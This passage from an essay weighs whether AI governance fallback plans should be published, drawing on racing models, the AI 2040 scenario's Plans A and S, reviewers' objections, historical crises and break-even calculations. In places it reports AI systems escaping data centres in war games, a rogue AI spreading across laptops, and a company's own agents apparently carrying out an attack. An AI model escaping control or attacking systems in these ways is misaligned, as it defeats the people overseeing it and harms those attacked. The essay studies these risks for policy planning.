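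When each team knows the other's capability as well as its own, a close race is the most dangerous. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.4, and would do so because it gains nothing by losing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

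In the bottom row, skill matters less and cutting corners matters more, so every figure is higher. But the teams are also less hostile, so a team that can see it is behind accepts defeat more readily, which lets the leader act more safely. In this case, full openness is less dangerous than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies can agree to advance no faster than safety research, with each ready to race if the other does.

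In the basic version of the model, each company can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, so that a company's new AI systems stay hidden until it releases them. A company that cheats can use the lag to build a lead before its rival responds. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies can't sustain a shared slower pace. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain it however long the lag, because racing is too dangerous even against a rival that never retaliates. At risk levels in between, they can sustain it only if the lag is short.

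The more dangerous companies believe AI to be, the less a lag in responding to cheating matters, and the less closely they need to watch each other. The figures here use the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations and assume that risk is constant once capability passes the safety level. The critical level is the level of risk at which lags stop mattering. Below half that level, companies can't sustain any slower pace. At 60% of it, they can sustain the slower pace only if a company that cheated could raise its profits by no more than about 9% before its rival's response took effect. That profit limit rises to about 42% at 80% of the critical level and about 84% at 90%.

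The two models differ mainly in what rivals learn and whether they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn who is ahead. Each then makes one choice that nobody can react to, so information can't deter anyone from cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival has sped up, and can speed up in return. Losing also matters less to these companies, because one that falls behind still earns something as long as there is no disaster.

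Real AI developers make many decisions over several years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but both effects could occur at once. A published plan to keep to a given pace as long as rivals do gives them information about behaviour, which helps both sides hold back. Kokotajlo's public estimate that the United States leads China by about six months is information about who is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, news of a lead that small could make both sides take more risks.

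Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if companies shared the research itself. In Gan's calculations, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months. If all three published every finding immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because nobody could get ahead and each company would bear all of the added risk from its own research.

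The 18-month figure is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project. Gan also points out that real openness falls short of this ideal because companies publish late, keep some research private, and have foreign rivals who read whatever they release.

### The dispute over research transparency

*AI 2040* proposes *total research transparency*, which is close to Gan's ideal. An essay by a METR staff member on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how it would work. Anyone could see almost everything that an AI company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Only the models' weights, customers' data and a little other sensitive information would stay secret. If one government disliked a technique that the other's companies were using, the two could discuss it and perhaps ban it.

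The essay argues that this would make rules much easier to enforce, because outsiders, including researchers at competing companies, could check for themselves. A company would also find it harder to give its models a secret loyalty to itself. But the essay concedes that the companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement faulted Plan A for allowing research into more efficient learning algorithms. The commenter warned that one such algorithm could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which rules about giant data centres wouldn't prevent. The commenter would make it a serious crime to spread advanced AI research beyond people with security clearance, as governments already do with nuclear weapons and military radar. China and the United States would place officials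 in each other's laboratories so that neither government mistook the secrecy for an attempt to get ahead. The commenter notes that Google published the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their models, and thinks the main benefit of keeping such research secret would be much slower progress.

The project first answered that Plan A already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. It also said that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety claims. It was still open to a stricter version if governments had the political will and someone could reduce those drawbacks.

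Another participant asked how the commenter's plan would work after somebody found the efficient algorithm, since both governments would have it and each could run it secretly. The commenter replied that there would still be a 95% chance of human extinction within three years, but that any delay gives humanity more time to find a way out. So the plan would delay the discovery but offer little protection afterward.

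Total transparency has a similar problem, because a secret project could read everything the open ones publish. The AI Futures Project relies on a secret project's lack of computing power to limit the damage. In the scenario's branch about Chinese cheating, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 1/400 of the world's 200 million at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project wants AI to advance mainly through more computing power, partly so that published ideas are worth less to a secret project.

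One reader pointed out that companies would invest less in research if competitors could use the results immediately. The project called this "a feature, not a bug", since it wants less investment in new algorithms. Others thought it was expecting too much. A company that finds a better method can still profit from using it first, and people could use published methods to improve models whose weights are already public. A commenter who had heard Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, on a podcast said Dean accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation and that transparency can't be relied on to cause it.

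The disagreement depends largely on whether the most capable AI will continue to need huge amounts of computing power. As long as it does, inspectors can count chips, and published algorithms give a cheat only limited help. But one published paper could make the treaty unenforceable if that need disappears. A reader argued that governments should treat a fall in the computing power needed as the main warning sign for the plan, rather than assume the need will stay high.

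Restricting publication is also easier to reverse than allowing it. Governments couldn't recall a published algorithm, but they could lift a restriction if it proved unnecessary, though they would have lost some safety research in the meantime. This favours opening research gradually, starting with the results of safety tests and leaving training methods until later.

### Publishing part of a plan

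Authors can publish a plan's goals and keep its triggers secret. The United States has done this for decades over Taiwan. It says it wants China and Taiwan to settle their dispute peacefully, but successive governments have mostly avoided saying whether American forces would fight if China attacked. China therefore can't plan an action that stays just short of provoking an American response.

This approach risks China guessing wrong and starting a war that a clear warning would have prevented. Keeping an AI treaty's triggers secret would also weaken the reassurance in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company holds back because it knows what will happen if it doesn't. A government or company can also change a secret trigger without anyone noticing.

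Authors can also let outside reviewers see more than the public does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI systems used inside the leading companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, read their full answers, and let the companies decide what to remove before publication.

METR's access was still limited. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR had to justify each question in advance by showing a clear connection to the risk. It couldn't ask open-ended questions such as how a company trained its models, and lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the replies. A friend of the essay's author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

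Secrecy also kept METR from consulting other experts. For months, only a few of its employees could discuss the material. In a related exercise, one employee tested a company's safeguards from the inside for three weeks and had to hide his reactions even from his manager. When METR could finally talk to more people, they raised many points it hadn't considered. A fallback plan that only a few approved reviewers had read could easily contain similar mistakes.

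Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in a company, of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, could shorten the time before rivals learn that the company has sped up. The evaluators could report only whether it was keeping to the agreed pace, without revealing how its models work or how far ahead it is. This would avoid most of the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But rivals would have to trust the evaluators, who can report only on the research they are allowed to see.

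Private briefings reach a rival without informing the public. AI companies could limit even these by having each chief executive tell an intermediary whether they were worried enough to discuss a pause. The intermediary would put two of them in touch only if both said yes, so neither would have to be the only one to admit being worried. However, an executive with no intention of pausing could say yes just to find out who else was worried.

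The Kennedy administration used a private message to help end the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months, provided that Moscow didn't present this as part of a deal. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles the next day. But he had no public promise about Turkey to cite if the Americans changed their minds, and much of the world thought he had given in for very little. Americans who didn't know about the message could conclude that President Kennedy had won by refusing to bargain, which would be a dangerous belief to hold in the next crisis.

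## What outside scrutiny and open preparation gain

Robert Kennedy made his offer over the Turkish missiles in private, so almost nobody could question it beforehand or learn from it afterwards. When a fallback plan is public, outsiders can find its mistakes, do their own part of the preparation, and hold the authors to what they wrote. A government that suddenly wants a plan in a crisis can also use one that already exists.

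### Plans that fail for the same reason

Advocates of breadth-first planning want several plans that depend on different conditions, so that they don't all fail together. Suppose three independent conditions each have a 70% chance of holding. A plan that needs all three works 34% of the time. With three plans that each need only one condition, and a different one each, at least one plan works 97% of the time.

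The 97% figure is too optimistic, because plans often fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments distrust each other so much that none of the three plans works, and that otherwise each works 87.5% of the time. Each plan still works 70% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to about 80%. Authors who share an assumption may not notice that all their plans depend on it. A chip engineer or a Chinese official is more likely to notice, but only if they can read the plans.

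### Preparing in the open

The other country has to do some of the preparation for a treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that chip smuggling could ruin a treaty that both the United States and China wanted, because the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are, and so couldn't prove that it wasn't hiding a secret project. He said it matters more for a treaty that the Chinese government can find those chips than that the US government can. If the United States planned for a treaty in secret, China would have less reason to start tracking its chips.

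Companies and charities can also start work before any government decides. In his introduction to the plan on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says the equipment for checking data centres would take one or two years to get ready, and he recently recommended grants to organisations developing it. Engineers can build such equipment only if they know what a treaty would require.

War games run by the AI Futures Project suggest that late preparation could be useless. In about 100 games, players acted as governments, companies and AI systems. The games usually started a few months before AI research became fully automated. The American and Chinese players quite often agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent system had escaped. The players weren't real heads of government, so the games are weak evidence of what leaders would do.

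A fallback that only a few people know about can also lapse without anyone else noticing. The German general staff had a plan for sending most of the army against Russia first, but stopped updating it in 1913. On 1 August 1914, the Kaiser briefly thought that France might stay neutral and asked to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise a deployment of that size. Governments would not publish a war plan, but they could publish a plan for inspecting data centres, and legislators could then ask every year whether the inspection equipment existed.

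### Holding authors to what they wrote

If authors publish what would make them change plans, readers can check whether they change plans when those conditions are met. Thomas Larsen drew a diagram of the conditions under which he would support each plan in *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo has said he would move towards Plan S if he saw evidence that agreements can last for decades. If such evidence appeared and he still recommended Plan A, critics could ask him why.

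A written plan also helps its authors correct misreadings. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, suggested that Plan A presents only three possible results of advanced AI: it takes everyone's jobs, makes one power dominant forever, or kills everybody. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points readers to the original passage and says its authors never claimed those were the only possibilities.

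Mixing forecasts with recommendations makes a story's authors harder to hold accountable, because they can defend an unwelcome event as realistic and an unlikely one as a goal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his group had noticed this problem before the launch and could have been clearer if they had delayed publication.

### Friedman's argument about crises

In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought economists should therefore keep alternatives to existing policies available until politicians were ready for them.

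Alexander applies this argument to *AI 2040*. He asks opponents of Plan A what they expect the government to do once a crisis is obvious, and whether they would prefer that. He also calls the plan a "floor". When a politician proposes banning data centres, or cutting safety rules to beat China, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

Governments sometimes change their minds quickly about AI. Kokotajlo's example is the Trump administration, which had opposed almost all AI regulation but then ordered restrictions on one of Anthropic's Claude models because people might get around its safeguards. This supports the first half of Friedman's argument, that alarming events make new policies possible, but not the second, since the administration doesn't seem to have taken the order from anyone's published plan. Mowshowitz argues from the same episode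 that governments without good tools will still act in a crisis, but will use whatever bad ones they can find.

Friedman's argument applies equally to bad ideas. A president who wanted to attack Chinese data centres could find a rough outline in *AI 2040*'s Plan B. Critics therefore need to find the faults in a published fallback before a crisis, while officials still have time to listen.

### What reviewers found in "AI 2040"

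The most detailed objection to *AI 2040* concerns computing power. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that Plan A would halt progress in AI software from about 2030 but let countries keep building data centres. He calculates from the AI Futures Project's own figures that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040.

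If the deal then broke down, the world could face a much faster *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. Davidson reports the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power would make the explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo's guess to Lawfare was that a hundred times the computing power makes research ten times faster. At that rate, the explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and, if the same ratio held for the next hundredfold increase, about four days in 2040. Even four days might be too little time for inspectors.

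Banned algorithms would pile up too. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms if they publish them, and the countries in the deal decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once.

Davidson raised the problem when he commented on a draft. The authors' existing answer was that each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed, but he doubts that either would. Fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first in a nuclear standoff, but under Plan A it could stop a country from punishing a cheat, because that country would lose its own data centres as well. The punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots so that the cheat couldn't rebuild, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

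*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises nearly the opposite worry, that a country might destroy the data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by crippling both economies. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them whether an AI project had become dangerous.

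Making the destruction less costly would reduce Davidson's worry but increase the other one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wants it to be costly enough that nobody would resort to it over a tariff, but not so costly that a country would let a rival overpower it instead. He conceded that if one country claimed to have made superintelligence safe, the others might be "too chicken" to destroy anything, but he thinks even that would be much better than the present race. An answer to Davidson was ready before publication, but it doesn't fully solve the problem.

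Davidson would instead freeze computing power first and let software improve slowly. If that proved dangerous, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. He admits that extra computing power probably makes AI safer to develop, partly because developers can use large models that reason in readable text. He also admits that software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects. Reviewers' suggestions need checking too, including Davidson's proposal to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without asking a human.

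A secret project might also discover a design that needs far fewer chips. When a reader raised this in the comments on Mowshowitz's review, someone replied that big leaps have been rare among projects with far less computing power than the leaders. Kokotajlo answers more generally that if a hidden project with 100,000 chips could build superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months, so the present race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. That is a good reason to want a slowdown, but it doesn't make Plan A enforceable.

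Monitoring devices can't check the judgement of the people who read their results. One critic noticed that when Kokotajlo's group describes how Plan A might fail, the monitoring works but regulators defer to companies, or leaders approve safety arguments they want to believe. Kokotajlo agrees that this is the group's "number one concern". Part of his answer is to make research public, so that a rival company can argue that a project is unsafe, much as opposing lawyers do in court. He recommends Plan S to anyone who finds the remaining risk too high. The critic wants officials to commit publicly to telling the truth and repairing the harm they cause, but proposes no new institution to make them do it.

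Nate Soares hopes that attempting Plan A could lead to a shutdown, but that depends on people heeding the warning signs. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares thinks humanity would have to be especially competent and lucky to do so. If it did, a published Plan S would give leaders a plan to switch to.

Some readers would rather go straight to Plan S. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a September 2026 discussion of how to turn Plan A into law, one participant argued that recent political momentum favoured it. Another repeated the objection that a ban would eventually collapse, and added that China would be stronger by then.

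### What the reviews changed

Criticism changed at least one major recommendation. Kokotajlo now prefers domestic regulation before a deal, and he attributes the change mostly to "feedback from a variety of people". He thinks China would take the talks more seriously if America had already made some sacrifices. Regulation would also bring benefits immediately, which would matter if a breakthrough came before negotiations finished. As a tentative first step, he suggested making the leading companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guessed that this might slow progress by a quarter or a half.

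In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the scenario's authors conceded that Plan A would "still work OK" without its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models. The author later accepted that without the ban, terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst. Readers of the original plan could easily have thought the ban was essential.

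These were changes of opinion more than revisions to the plan. In late July, Kokotajlo said his group hadn't yet worked out a version that starts with domestic regulation.

Some of the best criticism also came from people who had seen the scenario before publication. Davidson commented on a draft, and Richard Ngo advised the AI Futures Project for about a year. This weakens the case for publishing, since the authors could have got that criticism privately. But they left several of these objections unresolved, and officials could weigh them only once both the plan and the criticism were public.

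Reviewers paid much less attention to the fallbacks. None of the ten common objections that Mowshowitz lists is about the details of Plan B, C or D. But one reader found a fault in Plan S, which would let chip factories keep expanding, under regulation, while AI development stopped. If the shutdown ended after several decades, the race would resume with more and better chips. The reader suggested cutting chip production and banning research into more efficient chips. Publication is meant to help catch mistakes like this, but readers can find them only if the published fallback is detailed enough.

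### A break-even calculation

Suppose the first plan has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, a fallback has a 30% chance of working without outside review and a 45% chance with it. If the fallback stays secret, the chance that both plans fail is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Publishing the fallback lowers that chance to 0.5 × 0.55, or 27.5%, provided that doing so doesn't affect the first plan.

But publishing may also make the first plan more likely to fail. If its chance of failure rises to *f*, the chance that both plans fail is 0.55*f*, which stays below 35% as long as *f* is below about 64%. Publishing therefore makes it less likely that both plans fail if it raises the first plan's chance of failure by less than about 14 percentage points.

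The table shows how large a rise publishing can cause, in percentage points, before it does more harm than good.

| Review raises the fallback's success rate from 30% to | First plan fails 20% of the time | First plan fails 50% of the time | First plan fails 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 35% | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 45% | 5.5 | 13.6 | Any rise |

In the bottom right case, publishing is worthwhile even if it eliminates the first plan's remaining 15% chance. According to 80,000 Hours, *AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance, so publishing risks little if review makes the fallbacks much better. If review improves them by only two points, publishing does more harm than good once it lowers Plan A's chance by more than about 2.5 points.

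Two assumptions in the calculation favour publishing. The first is that the alternative is no review at all, but authors can also show a draft to people they trust. If private review raised the fallback's success rate to 40%, the chance of both plans failing would be 30%, and publishing would be better only if it raised the first plan's failure rate by less than 4.5 points. The second assumption is that a successful fallback is as good as a successful first plan. If it were only half as good, the original limit of 14 points would drop to about 5.

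The calculation, however, includes only the benefits of review. If publishing also let other people prepare, and their preparation raised the fallback's success rate from 45% to 55%, the limit would rise to about 28 points. Preparation could therefore matter as much as finding errors, particularly for a fallback that many organisations have to carry out together.

### Three fallbacks compared

The costs and benefits differ greatly between kinds of fallback. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments and evidence in earlier sections.

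| | Government's emergency plan for an AI system out of control | Developer's statement that it will continue if rivals do | State's plan to sabotage a rival's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort on the first plan | Low: a disaster plan reassures few people, though companies might count on a rescue | Medium: staff no longer face the threat of a pause | Low: the risk of war makes a treaty more attractive |
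| Signal of defeat | Low: governments plan for many disasters they are trying to prevent | High: the company appears not to expect restraint from others | Medium: rivals may think the state has given up on a treaty, unless sabotage is the penalty for breaking one |
| Legitimacy for racing | Low: it gives nobody a reason to go faster | High: each company can use the others as an excuse | Varies: it deters a bid for dominance, but a threat against any AI project could make rivals hurry |
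| Information for rivals | Low, if access codes and weak points stay secret | Medium: rivals learn that the company won't wait for them | High, if the plan includes targets or methods |
| Outside scrutiny | High: engineers and other governments can look for gaps | Medium: outsiders can judge the conditions but not always the company's evidence about its rivals | Low: outsiders can judge the trigger but not the secret methods |
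| Open preparation | High: data-centre operators and police need to know their roles | Medium: regulators learn which safeguards they would have to require | Low: the target can prepare as well |

A developer's wording can change these ratings. "We will continue unless our rivals stop" and "we will stop if our rivals do" commit a company to much the same behaviour, but the second gives rivals a reason to stop and is harder to use as an excuse, especially if the company explains what evidence it would accept. Governments can learn from either version that they can't rely on one company to pause alone.

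A sabotage plan like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose gains least from publication, because its methods have to stay secret. Outsiders could still usefully debate what should trigger an attack, since a mistake about when to attack could start a war.

Emergency plans gain most from being published, but the published examples lack detail. China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks it covers. It is a general framework for all disasters, from floods to epidemics, and leaves detailed measures to ministries and local authorities. Foreign governments can learn from it that Beijing considers AI a possible source of emergencies, but it has no instructions for data-centre operators on whom to call or what to switch off. The high ratings in the table therefore apply only to a more detailed plan.

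July's break-in at Hugging Face suggests that such a plan would need a way to identify whose system carried out an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For about a week, even a government with full power to shut the system down might not have known whose it was.

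California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident, so they don't limit how long it can go unnoticed. An emergency plan would also need a way for victims, cloud providers and AI companies to compare evidence quickly.

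Switching off the right data centre might not be enough. In several of the AI Futures Project's war games, a rogue AI system had already left the data centres and was moving between ordinary laptops while the police searched for it. Governments would have to find the copies, warn other countries and talk to each other over networks the system might have broken into. Companies and foreign officials would have to help with most of this, and they can only rehearse a plan if they have seen it.
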